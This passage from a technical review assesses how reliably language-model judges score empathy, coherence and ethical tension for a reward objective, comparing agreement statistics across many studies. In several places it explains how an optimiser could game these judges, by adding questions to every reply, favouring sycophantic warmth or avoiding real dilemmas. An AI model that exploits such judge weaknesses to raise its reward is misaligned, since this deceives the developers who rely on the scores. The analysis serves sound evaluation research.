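### Twenty-one questions about supportive replies

The most detailed test of how well models score the behaviour is an earlier study by the same group, *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026). Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues collected ratings of 200 text conversations in which one person describes a problem and another offers support. The conversations came from four collections, each with its own rating framework, and the frameworks contain 21 questions in total.

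Three of the paper's authors, all specialists in communication, were the experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, answered the same questions at temperature zero. Its prompt contained several pages of guidance on supportive communication and three examples with expert scores. Agreement, measured as the median weighted kappa over the 21 questions, was 0.60 between the model and the experts' median rating, and 0.58 between pairs of experts. It was only 0.33 between crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online) and the experts.

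The comparison slightly favours the model, because the median of three experts is steadier than the rating of one. If kappa behaves roughly like a correlation, a fourth expert as good as the others would reach about 0.58 / √((1 + 2 × 0.58) / 3) = 0.68 against the average of the three. The model therefore came close to expert level without quite reaching it. The median also hides large differences between questions:

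| What the question asks about | Kappa between pairs of experts | Kappa between model and experts |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.62 to 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Exploring the person's experiences and feelings | 0.74 to 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Giving unsolicited advice | 0.54 to 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Validating emotions | 0.25 to 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Empathy, as a single overall question | 0.51 to 0.62 | 0.35 |
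| Dismissing emotions | 0.35 to 0.51 | 0.17 |

The model did best on behaviours that are easy to spot in the text. For example, a supporter who encourages someone to say more usually asks a question. Dismissal is harder to spot. In one conversation the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats a personal loss as something that happens to everyone, but one crowdworker thought it validated the person's emotions.

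Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all rated dismissal unreliably. In additional tests, with and without step-by-step reasoning, their kappa for this question never exceeded 0.14. Optimising for such ratings would therefore do little to discourage dismissive replies.

The single overall question most closely matches E in the three-term objective, and the model did poorly on it even though the experts agreed moderately well. This is a good reason to ask several narrow questions about empathy, provided they measure different things. One framework asks separately whether a reply would make someone feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen. The experts' answers overlapped so much that Kumar and colleagues called these questions redundant.

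The two replies to the woman whose father got lost show why a high median isn't enough. Neither reply asks her anything, so both would get the lowest mark for encouraging her to say more, the question the model scores most reliably. The replies differ in how they validate her feelings (the model's kappa was 0.63), give advice (0.66) and dismiss her distress (0.17). The prompt's guidance also treats unsolicited advice as a failure of empathy, so the blunt reply would lose marks for telling her to take the keys, even if the advice is sound.

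The more the experts agreed with each other on a question, the more the model tended to agree with them, with a correlation of 0.67 between the two sets of kappas over the 21 questions. A developer can therefore have two or three experts rate a small sample first, and drop or rewrite any question on which they disagree.

### What recipients say

The experts rated the replies as observers, and the people who had asked for support often disagreed with them. On the six questions for which Kumar and colleagues had recipients' ratings, the median kappa with recipients was 0.11 for experts and 0.33 for crowdworkers. Most recipients gave scores from 5 to 7 on a seven-point scale. Weighted kappa counts a constant offset as disagreement, so some of the experts' disagreement with recipients may reflect the recipients' higher scores rather than a different ranking. Kumar and colleagues also suspect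 that the crowdworkers came closer partly because they too scored generously. Still, a judge that copied the experts perfectly would be a poor guide to how these recipients said they felt.

Models have done somewhat better at predicting how clients rate their relationship with a counsellor, which is related to empathy but broader. *CARE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 793 text counselling sessions from a Chinese platform. After the sessions, clients had rated their emotional bond with the counsellor. These ratings correlated at 0.37 with GPT-4o's predictions, at 0.40 with those of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, and at only 0.22 with the counsellors' own ratings. A small model trained on client ratings and written explanations of them did better than the prompted models, so the transcripts contain information about the clients' experience that the prompted models miss.

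Recipients' ratings can also be unreliable. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) compared versions of a chatbot that coaches people to exercise. Some participants rated the version designed to lack empathy as the most empathetic, although the researchers thought the difference was obvious. Users still benefited from the more empathetic versions. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), people who were optimistic about AI saw more empathy in the texts they rated, and ratings varied considerably from person to person.

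A language-model judge's scores can correlate well with one group of human raters and barely at all with another. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from two panels. The correlations were between 0.43 and 0.61 for three experts and between 0.03 and 0.07 for five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' average ratings were reliable, so random error can't explain the gap. Rating summaries is a different task from rating empathy, but the result supports deciding whose opinion an empathy score should predict before collecting ratings.

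### Ranking systems and ranking replies

Judges look most accurate when the comparison is between whole systems. Badawi and colleagues, whose GPT-4o results illustrated the effect of leniency, tested three other judges on the same 1,000 conversations and against the same experts. Each judge scored replies from nine systems, with these results for empathy:

| Judge | Consistency ICC (95% interval) | Absolute ICC | Leniency | Remaining spread for one reply |
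|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.91 (0.43 to 0.96) | 0.47 | +0.64 | 0.88 |
| o4-mini | 0.88 (0.48 to 0.95) | 0.50 | +0.58 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.84 (0.40 to 0.92) | 0.38 | +0.70 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 (0.33 to 0.89) | 0.29 | +0.82 | 0.85 |

All four judges ranked the systems much as the experts did, but their scores were about 0.6 to 0.8 points too high on a five-point scale. The intervals are wide because each ICC is calculated from only nine averages. GPT-4o's interval runs from 0.33 to 0.89, which is poor to good by Badawi and colleagues' classification.

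The last column shows how much a judge's score for a single reply typically differs from the human score after correcting for the judge's constant leniency. It is calculated by subtracting the squared leniency from the mean squared difference between the judge's scores and the human scores, then taking the square root. For GPT-4o, 1.391 − 0.817² = 0.72, and the square root is 0.85. Even after correction, GPT-4o's score for one reply typically differs from the human score by most of a point, so we can infer little about single replies from these results.

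Errors in the experts' ratings also contribute to that spread. If the errors are independent, averaging over 1,000 conversations shrinks a spread of 0.85 to about 0.03. The systems' human averages have a standard deviation of about 0.3, so the differences between systems are easy to see in the averages. A best-of-n program has only a single score for each reply. Replies to one message may well differ by more than the systems' averages do, but a single score could separate them reliably only if they differed a great deal.

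*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) shows the same effect for other qualities. Across 300 samples of model behaviour, correlations between the judges' average rating and the human average ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. Agreement was substantially higher when the comparison used each model's average rating, even though the researchers had chosen the samples to cover a wide range of scores.

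### Warm replies that miss the point

Chatbots are good at sounding warm, so an empathy judge has to detect warmth that doesn't respond to what the person needs. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, tested three judges on this. They wrote 20 conversation scripts of up to ten turns in which the user gradually raises something difficult, such as a crisis or a growing dependence on the chatbot. Chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each went through every script five times, producing 3,000 messages. The three judges, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then scored every message from 0 to 5 on six qualities.

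The rubric defines empathy as attunement to the user and limits the score to 3 for validation that is merely performed. Krippendorff's alpha among the three judges was 0.24 for empathy, the lowest of the six qualities. A psychologist rated 173 of the messages, and the intraclass correlation between those ratings and the judges' average was 0.18 for empathy. For the individual judges, it was 0.35 for Claude, 0.05 for Gemini and 0.02 for GPT.

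Carelessness by the psychologist is unlikely to explain this, because the ICC for boundary safety (whether the chatbot avoids encouraging dependence) was 0.69. In the largest disagreements about empathy, the judges gave 4 or 5 to warm but hollow messages that the psychologist scored 1 or 2, even though the judges' prompt included the cap. Writing a limit into a rubric therefore doesn't ensure that a judge applies it, but a developer can check by adding deliberately hollow replies to the test set.

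In one conversation, a user was in immediate danger of self-harm and the chatbot stayed warm but did not bring in help. Gemini rated the chatbot's empathy 5 and the psychologist rated it 0. The 0 also reflects how broad this definition of empathy is. Someone who defines empathy as kindness might call the same message kind but unsafe, and score it much higher.

Models may recognise excessive validation better when asked about it directly. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, gave people and models a six-item questionnaire about replies at five levels of validation. The models' ratings reproduced the five levels but were not calibrated to the human ratings. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found a consistent link between sycophancy and perceived empathy, so people can confuse the two as well.

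Separate scores are an alternative to a cap. The judge in *FIGS* (2026) applies seven rules for sycophancy and three for what it calls "calibrated validation". A reply can then get credit for acknowledging a painful experience and still lose marks for accepting a false claim. Adding a sycophancy penalty to the three-term objective would do something similar, but it would add another weight to choose.

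### Self-preference and the limits of the study

Keeman and Keeman also checked whether the judges favoured messages from their own vendors. They used a weighted composite of the six scores, so the results do not apply to empathy alone. Gemini scored Google's messages 0.99 points higher than the other two judges did on average. GPT and Claude each scored their own vendor's messages 0.12 points lower than the other judges did.

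These figures mix self-preference with general leniency. Over all the messages, Gemini's average was 4.56, GPT's 4.05 and Claude's 3.67. Because each vendor supplied a third of the messages, these averages are enough to work out how each judge treated the other vendors:

| Judge | Gap on its own vendor's messages | Gap on the other vendors' messages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.99 | +0.56 | +0.43 |
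| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.12 | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.12 | −0.89 | +0.77 |

Each gap is the judge's average score minus the average of the other two judges on the same messages. By this measure, more than half of Gemini's apparent self-preference disappears, and Claude is much less strict with Anthropic's messages than with the others. This may not be favouritism, because judges have less room to disagree about clearly good messages, and Anthropic's may have been better. But the evidence doesn't support treating Gemini as the only judge that may be biased towards its own vendor.

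The study's human evidence is weak because its only psychologist works for Keeman and Keeman's company and helped to design the rubric. Keeman and Keeman also offer their own judge, which they trained on scores corrected with the psychologist's help, so they have an interest in showing that general-purpose judges fail. They acknowledge that their judge's advantage over those models follows from how they constructed its target. The alpha of 0.24 is stronger evidence than the ICC of 0.18 because it doesn't depend on the psychologist, but it can't show which judge is right.

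### Scoring human therapists

Results are better for human therapists' words. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (Chen, Swartz and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of 1,610 sessions with 37 clients. GPT-4o-mini scored each therapist utterance three times on four components of empathy, and the researchers averaged the scores. Three trained students rated 50 utterances for each component to check the model's scores.

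| Component | ICC among students | ICC between model and students |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction (expressing warmth or concern) | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Interpretation (showing an understanding of the client) | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Exploration (asking about feelings and experiences) | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Reflection (restating or building on what the client said) | 0.65 | 0.66 |

These ICCs measure the reliability of an average over several raters, which is higher than the reliability of a single rater. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the single-rater figure as R / (k − (k − 1)·R), where R is the reliability of the average and k is the number of raters. If the model and the students' average count as two raters, the results of 0.60 to 0.75 correspond to about 0.43 to 0.60. The students were not clinicians, and Chen and colleagues warn against reading the figures as agreement with expert judgment.

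Clients disclosed more in their next turn after utterances with higher empathy scores (standardised coefficient 0.086). This is some evidence that the scores are valid, but the effect is small. GPT-4o-mini scored both empathy and disclosure, so errors common to both sets of scores could have contributed to the association.

Chen and colleagues found that three of the four empathy components (interpretation, reflection and emotional reaction) varied together, while the fourth, exploration, was largely independent. Asking questions was also among the behaviours that Gemini scored most reliably in the 21-question study. If a developer adds the components into one total, an optimiser could raise that total by adding questions to every reply, while the other three components change little.

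### Why the results differ

The four main studies use different statistics, so their figures are not directly comparable. They also differ in what they asked the judges to do:

| Study | Text | Human reference | Unit of comparison | Agreement on empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Replies by people | Three communication experts | One conversation | Median kappa 0.60 |
| Badawi and colleagues | Replies by nine models | Three experts with psychiatric training | Average for one system | Consistency ICC 0.84 to 0.91 |
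| Keeman and Keeman | Messages by three chatbots | One psychologist | One message | ICC 0.18 |
| Chen and colleagues | Utterances by therapists | Three trained students | One utterance | Averaged-rater ICC 0.60 to 0.75 |

Different definitions of empathy probably explain some of the gap. Most of the questions in the studies by Kumar and Chen are about a particular behaviour, while Keeman and Keeman ask whether the behaviour suits the person and the moment. A reply can contain every recommended phrase and still be wrong for the person or the moment.

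Another difference is who wrote the text. People vary in whether they acknowledge a feeling at all, so a judge can rank their replies fairly well by checking for this. Language models acknowledge feelings more routinely. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), readers gave replies from three models average empathy scores of 4.14 to 4.20, compared with 3.71 for replies by people with a background in psychology. If nearly every reply acknowledges the feeling, the judge has to rely on subtler differences.

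Language-model judges can miss differences in empathy that human raters notice. *EmplifAI* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge of replies to Japanese patients. Some of its largest disagreements with human raters were over replies that offered polite, positive and constructive suggestions. Gemini gave these replies full marks, but the human raters marked them down because they were looking for emotional validation.

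Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between replies, so it falls when the replies are closer in quality, even if the judge's errors stay the same size. Suppose the error variance is 0.4. If the variance between replies is 1.0, as it might be for a mixed set of human replies, reliability is 1.0 / 1.4, or about 0.71. If the replies all come from one good model and their variance is 0.15, reliability is 0.15 / 0.55, or about 0.27. Kumar and colleagues drew most of their conversations from across the range of earlier crowd scores, including the top and bottom quarters. The same judge would be less reliable on replies from a policy that already writes good ones.

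In *ES-MemEval* (2026), a benchmark for long-term emotional support, weighted kappa between the judge and human raters was 0.57 for one version of a chatbot and 0.19 for another, whose human ratings were nearly all at the top of the scale. Yet the judge and the human raters gave identical scores more often for the second version, 86.7% of the time against 70% for the first. Each figure comes from only about 30 dialogues, so the size of the drop in kappa is uncertain.

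Two judges can also disagree about which replies from a good model are better. In *The Biased Oracle* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 scored explanations of medical diagnoses that the same two models had written. Nearly all the average scores for cognitive empathy (understanding the patient's perspective) were between 2.8 and 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 3. Scores for affective empathy (sharing the patient's emotion) varied more, but the two judges' empathy ratings correlated at less than 0.5. Both judges' scores were also further from the human average when the human raters disagreed with each other, although the only raters were four members of the research team.

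None of the four main studies reports a within-prompt correlation for empathy, the figure that best-of-n selection depends on. The nearest evidence comes from pairwise judging of replies to patients. *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) added a tie option to an existing method that forced a judge to pick the more empathetic of two replies. This made the verdicts more consistent with human ratings, which suggests that some of the forced choices had been close to arbitrary. A selection program can also allow ties and use another score, such as coherence, to choose between the tied replies.

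## How reliable coherence and logical-consistency scores are

Published prompts use "coherence" for at least four qualities. It can mean that sentences are grammatical and easy to follow, that each sentence bears on the ones around it, that nothing in the text contradicts anything else, or, for an AI agent that acts as well as writes, that its actions match its words. This ambiguity complicates scoring, although coherence looks easier to score than empathy because the evidence for it is in the text and not in how a reader feels.

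A text can have one of these qualities without the others. A weather report followed by a recipe is readable but disconnected. If a household robot offers to play soothing music and then turns on the bathroom tap, its offer is well worded, but its action makes no sense.

### How published prompts differ

Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *EmpathyAgent*, tested how simulated household robots respond to someone who needs emotional support. GPT-4-turbo scored the responses on several qualities, including coherence, for which it had two prompts. When the robot only had to describe the situation, GPT-4-turbo judged the content's logical consistency and overall coherence. When the robot had to plan or act, GPT-4-turbo judged whether the robot's words and actions matched, and whether each was consistent on its own. On 50 samples, the intraclass correlation (ICC) between GPT-4-turbo and human raters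 averaged about 0.75 across seven qualities, so the average doesn't show how well either coherence prompt works.

In *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 compared replies from models trained in two different ways and picked a winner on each of five criteria. The coherence criterion combined clarity, logic, self-consistency and flow. The reply that won the most criteria won overall, so a reply that contradicted itself could still win overall by winning the other four.

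The prompt in *TrustJudge* (2025) similarly mixes logical flow, structure, consistent argument and readability. The one in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) covers only how well a reply is organised. It also omits the message being answered, so a well-organised answer to the wrong question could get full marks. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, used one coherence prompt, found a flaw in it and wrote another.

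| Prompt | Readable language | Connected ideas | No contradictions | Words match actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Ge and colleagues, for plans and actions | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Choi and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| *TrustJudge* | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Razdan and Balamurugan, original | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
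| Razdan and Balamurugan, corrected | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A single score for several qualities is hard to interpret. A clumsy reply with a sound argument and a polished reply that contradicts itself could both score 3, and an optimiser would treat them as equally good.

### A fluent reply that contradicts itself

Suppose the woman whose father got lost receives a third reply, the *inconsistent reply*. It says she should keep her promise to her father and that nobody else needs to know. It then says she should ring his doctor in the morning and describe what happened. The sentences are clear and the tone is kind, but she can't follow both pieces of advice.

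If coherence means readable language, the inconsistent reply deserves a 5. If it means an absence of contradictions, a 2 seems generous enough. Suppose that people would give the reply 4 for empathy and 3 for ethical tension, and that the warm and blunt replies get 4 for coherence under either definition. With all weights at 1, the three-term objective gives these totals:

| | E | T | C, as readable language | J | C, as no contradictions | J |
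|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm reply | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Blunt reply | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Inconsistent reply | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 3 |

Changing only the definition of coherence moves the inconsistent reply from first place to last. Razdan and Balamurugan's two prompts could differ in a similar way. The original includes an instruction not to consider whether an answer is logical, while the corrected one lists internal contradictions as a reason for a lower score.

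### Agreement with expert ratings

Researchers have long tested coherence scores on SummEval, a 2021 collection of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated each summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Coherence covers whether the sentences are logically connected, internally consistent and easy to follow. Fluency covers only whether individual sentences are well formed. Consistency covers whether the summary contradicts the article, and relevance covers whether it keeps the important content.

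G-Eval, a method published in 2023, gives a judge the definition of one criterion and a form to fill in, then takes the probability-weighted score. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, followed this procedure with two newer open models and rounded each result to a whole number. They compared the scores with the experts' median rating on 320 SummEval summaries, using Krippendorff's alpha:

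| Criterion | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | −0.11 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.52 |

On coherence, both judges did much better than chance but fell short of the experts' agreement with each other. The negative values for fluency are probably due more to the rubric than to an inability to recognise good sentences. The judges' rubric required summaries to have no formatting problems, and every SummEval summary is in lower case. A judge that marks all of them down can get a negative alpha, as the judge with a constant offset of 0.8 did. The crowdworkers also had a negative alpha for fluency, at −0.39, so the rubric may not fully explain the judges' values.

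A language-model judge matched people well on fluency in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026). The Pearson correlation between judge and human scores was 0.86 on 100 outputs, and the two averages differed by only 0.05. The human raters used the same rubric as the judge, which removes one source of disagreement.

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports sufficient agreement between the judge and people on fluency, but less on whether a text followed its instruction. In 176 cases, the judge rated the text as strongly related to the instruction and people rated it as weakly related. Many of these texts only elaborated on the prompt, for example by defining "belief" in response to "Explain a belief". A coherence prompt that includes relevance to the question could produce the same disagreement.

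A judge's reported score may also leave out information that is present in the model. Haldar and colleagues recorded each judge's internal activations just before it gave a score, and trained a simple classifier to predict the expert rating from a few dozen features of those activations. On coherence, the classifier reached an alpha of 0.68 for both models. However, it had 1,280 expert ratings to learn from, and summaries of the same article could appear in both the training and the test data, so it may have learned the experts' habits or features of particular articles. Still, some of the judges' disagreement with experts seems to arise when the model converts its assessment into a number, and calibrating the scores against expert ratings might reduce this disagreement.

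Judges also agree with each other less on coherence than on some vaguer qualities. *Interrupting the Loop* (2026) used judges from different model families to score text from base language models (models without chat training). The rank correlations between judges were 0.71 and 0.65 for coherence, 0.85 and 0.75 for surprise, and 0.77 and 0.80 for connection, which was scored separately. Coherence scores for summaries also changed the most when Bellibatlu and colleagues reworded their prompts.

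### When human raters disagree

Human ratings are a useful check on a language-model judge only if the human raters agree with each other. Bonzi, Bourgeade and colleagues (2026), in *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System*, found little sign of such agreement on coherence. They recorded 240 practice consultations in which French medical students played both doctor and patient, and generated 792 more with language models. GPT-4o-mini scored the dialogues for naturalness, fluency and coherence. To check its scores, six people without medical training rated four dialogues each, which gave two human ratings for each of 12 dialogues.

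| Quality | ICC between people | Pearson, judge and human average | Spearman, judge and human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Fluency | −0.13 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Coherence | −0.04 | 0.76 | 0.45 |

The coherence results are puzzling because the judge appears to agree with the average human rating even though the raters don't agree with each other. Because human ratings contain random error, even a perfect judge's expected correlation with the average rating is only the square root of that average's reliability. The Spearman–Brown formula calculates this reliability from the number of raters and r, the reliability of a single rater. If r is zero, the expected correlation is zero however many raters there are. With two raters, r would have to be at least 0.41 for the expected correlation to reach 0.76.

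With 12 dialogues and two ratings each, the usual 95% interval around an ICC of −0.04 runs from about −0.57 to 0.52. The sample is therefore too small to tell whether the raters agree moderately or the 0.76 is due to chance. The lower rank correlation suggests that one or two unusual dialogues could account for much of the 0.76.

When human raters don't agree, comparing a judge's scores with theirs can't validate the judge. A low correlation might mean a bad judge or noisy ratings, and a high one might be chance. Adding raters helps if each of them detects the same quality at least faintly. If the correlation between raters is 0.2, the highest correlation a judge can be expected to reach with their average rises from 0.58 with two raters to 0.85 with ten. But if some raters are marking grammar and others are looking for contradictions, their average measures an unintended mixture of the two,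 and the rubric needs fixing before anyone collects more ratings.

GPT-4o-mini did better with a checklist. Each practice scenario came with a list of things the doctor should do, such as asking about allergies, and the model marked each item as done or not done. On 67 recorded dialogues, its total scores had an ICC of 0.41 with the human evaluators' scores, rising to 0.85 for scenarios that involved only a patient and no documents to interpret. Bonzi and colleagues call these results preliminary, but the results support replacing a general coherence question with narrower ones, such as whether any two pieces of advice conflict.

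### Inserting errors on purpose

A developer can also test a judge without human ratings by damaging a good text and checking whether its score falls. FBI, a 2024 test described in *MAWILE* (2026), adds known flaws to replies to see whether judges detect them.

*Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) describes a test for automatic measures of coherence. The test damages texts in nine ways, at several levels of severity. The damage includes contradictions, reversed causes and effects, topic drift, shuffled sentences and shuffled words. Harmless rewriting also shifts scores, so the test compares each damaged text with the most heavily rewritten harmless version of the same original. A measure passes only if it penalises the damage more than the rewriting.

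The same design would work for an LLM judge and can show which meaning of coherence the judge applies. Shuffling words makes the language unreadable. Shuffling sentences breaks the connections between ideas but leaves each sentence intact. Adding a well-written contradiction may disrupt neither the language nor those connections.

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, choose between original answers and damaged copies. The copies had shuffled sentences, missing sentences, altered numbers, missing names or repeated padding. In English, the model chose the original 81.5% of the time, but its verdict stayed the same for only 63% of pairs when the order of the two answers was swapped. The test used only ten English originals, and the accuracy figure combines all five kinds of damage, so accuracy on shuffled sentences alone could be much lower.

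Some language models barely lower their ratings even when an answer is severely damaged. *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (2025) compares ratings of answers before and after the organisers shuffled the words or swapped in unrelated material. Gemma-3-27b's average rating fell from 82.9 to 32.9, but Mistral-7b's fell only from 62.5 to 55.4. The models rated the answers as a whole, not their coherence, but a model that barely penalises such damage is unlikely to detect a subtle contradiction.

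None of these tests adds an invalid step to an otherwise sound argument, although reversing a cause and its effect comes close. A developer who wants a score for logic would have to write tests that do. One could add a sentence to the warm reply saying that the father must be safe to drive because he has never had an accident.

### Coherence as a cut-off

Experiments that change a model's behaviour often treat coherence as a constraint. Activation steering, for example, alters a model's internal activations while it writes, to strengthen or weaken a trait such as sycophancy. Too strong a change turns the text into gibberish, and a low sycophancy score for gibberish would not be useful evidence about the steering. One steering method that Razdan and Balamurugan tried reduced average coherence to 0 out of 100 for every model and trait.

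Researchers who study steering therefore often discard replies below a coherence cut-off before comparing trait scores. Studies of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in general, use the same filter. Applying it to the three-term objective means maximising wE·E − wT·T among replies whose coherence is at least c, so that extra empathy cannot make up for incoherence.

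If an evaluation discards replies that score below a coherence cut-off, its figures describe only the replies that remain. Suppose that 20 of a model's 100 replies are harmful, and the cut-off removes 40 replies, 5 of them harmful. The share of harmful replies rises from 20% to 25% (15 of 60), although the model has not changed. Anyone comparing two models needs to know how many replies the filter removed from each. They also need to know what counted as incoherent, since the filter will remove some fluent, harmful replies if the judge scores false claims as incoherent.

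Multiplying by coherence is a softer alternative. Razdan and Balamurugan used this formula in a side experiment on weakening traits:

S = (b − t) · a / 100

Here b and t are the trait scores before and after steering, and a is coherence after steering. If the trait score falls by 40 points, S is 36 when coherence is 90 and only 8 when coherence is 20. The formula fails when steering strengthens the trait by mistake. If the trait score rises by 40 points, S is −36 when coherence is 90 and −8 when coherence is 20, so the less coherent text gets the better score.

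### Replacing a flawed coherence prompt

Razdan and Balamurugan mainly asked whether a conceptor, a filter fitted to a model's activations, added anything to the rest of their steering method. They tested three small models on four traits, including sycophancy and hallucination, and compared 480 pairs of replies written with and without the filter. Gemini 2.5 Flash first scored coherence using a prompt from Persona Vectors, a 2025 study by another team. The instructions were to ignore whether an answer was correct, but to reserve a score of 100 for answers with "no hallucinations". Because hallucination was also one of the traits, the same false claim could count as both hallucination and incoherence.

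The corrected prompt covers intelligibility, grammar, connected ideas and a consistent train of thought. Under this prompt, false claims should not lower the score, but internal contradictions can. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rescored all 960 replies with it.

The new scores changed some of the comparisons but not the conclusion. For the smallest model and the hallucination trait, replies written with the filter had scored 0.125 points higher for coherence on average, and the gap grew to 1.875. For the same model and sycophancy, the gap went from −0.625 to 1.25. The intervals for all twelve new gaps included zero, so there was still no clear evidence that the filter affected coherence. Razdan and Balamurugan changed the judge and the prompt together, so it is impossible to tell which caused the shifts. They also had no human ratings to show whether the new scores were more accurate.

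In 195 of the 480 pairs, the two replies happened to be identical. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave both replies the same score in 193 of these pairs, but in the other two its scores differed by 10 and 20 points, even at temperature zero. If a cut-off fell between a pair's two scores, only one of the identical replies would pass.

### Scores near the top of the scale

Of the 960 new scores, 872 were 100. In seven of the twelve combinations of model and trait, every reply got 100. If a best-of-n program drew four replies at random from one combination, all four would tie at 100 about three-quarters of the time. Coherence would then add the same amount to every J, and the choice would depend entirely on empathy and ethical tension. (Low variance also weakens a term's effective weight, which matters when combining scores.)

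The same problem arises in training. GRPO, the training method that Choi and colleagues compared with their own, generates several replies to one prompt and rewards each according to how far its score is above or below the group's average. If every reply gets a 5 for coherence, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the coherence score.

Differences in coherence scores may partly reflect style. In the French study, GPT-4o-mini gave dialogues generated by four models average scores between 4.20 and 4.42, while the students' recorded dialogues averaged 3.91. Bonzi and colleagues suspect that the judge may favour polished machine-written text over real speech with its hesitations. If so, an optimiser could raise the score by making a virtual patient's speech less realistic.

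Scores clustered near the top can mean that nearly all the replies are coherent or that the judge is missing their faults. Inserting errors on purpose helps to show which. If a reply still scores 100 after someone adds a plain contradiction, the judge is missing contradictions, and the score can't serve as a check on logic. If the score falls sharply, the judge can at least detect a broken reply, which is enough for a cut-off because a cut-off doesn't require ranking the good replies.

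## How reliable ethical-tension scores are

Ethical tension seems to have no standard measure. Researchers have measured related quantities, such as how wrong an act is or whether a reply mentions the considerations that experts think it should. Whether any of these could serve as T in the three-term objective depends on what T means.

### Three meanings of ethical tension

Ethical tension can mean a conflict between values in the situation, such as the woman's promise to her father and the safety of other people on the road. It can also mean the conflict that a reply acknowledges, for example by naming both the promise and the danger. Or it can mean a conflict between the reply and a norm, such as not leaving strangers exposed to a danger one could prevent.

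A few published instructions deal with conflict in the situation. In *RoleCDE* (2026), a benchmark for models that play characters, annotators label the conflict between two values as significant, moderate or non-significant. They consider whether the values are explicitly opposed, whether choosing one option necessarily sacrifices the other value, and whether the conflict would constrain the decision. They must not bring in their own moral preferences. The labels run from 0 for a significant conflict to 2 for a non-significant one, so a developer who used them unchanged in the objective would accidentally reverse the ethical-tension term.

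*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reserves one label for duties that exclude each other. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) prompts a model to find the tension in a list of points that experts wrote about the dilemma, and to defer to that list over its own reading. None of these instructions produces a score for a reply.

To see how much the meaning matters, suppose the policy writes two more replies to the woman. The *candid reply* says that she is torn between her promise and other people's safety, and that both matter. It suggests telling her father that she can't keep this secret, then arranging a driving assessment and other ways for him to get around. The *evasive reply* says that worry like hers is exhausting and suggests a warm drink and an early night. Suppose people would give both replies 4 for empathy and 4 for coherence. With all weights at 1, the totals are:

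| Reply | E + C | T in the situation | J | T acknowledged | J | T against the safety norm | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 9 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Blunt | 6 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Candid | 8 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Evasive | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 4 |

If T measures the conflict that a reply acknowledges, the candid reply ranks last, and the two replies that never mention the danger rank first. An optimiser that pushes this score down will train the policy to ignore real dilemmas. The candid reply ranks first if T instead measures conflict with the safety norm, but that result depends on the choice of norm. Under a norm of keeping promises, the warm reply would get a low T and the blunt one a high T.

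### Which sign the term should have

Tension in the situation is the same for every reply to one message, so subtracting it can't change which reply scores highest. The subtraction does matter when a system compares scores across messages or conversations, because a chatbot could then raise J by steering people away from hard subjects.

If the score measures acknowledged tension, subtracting it from the reward penalises replies that are candid about a real dilemma. Adding it would teach the policy to raise moral dilemmas in ordinary requests, such as one for a pancake recipe. A better approach is to penalise the gap between two scores with the term −w·|A − S|, where A is the conflict that the reply acknowledges and S is the conflict in the situation. The gap is 0 for the candid reply and 4 for the evasive one. However, errors in either score affect the penalty.

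The minus sign suits only the conflict between a reply and a norm, and only if the rubric names the norm.

### Rating how serious an act is

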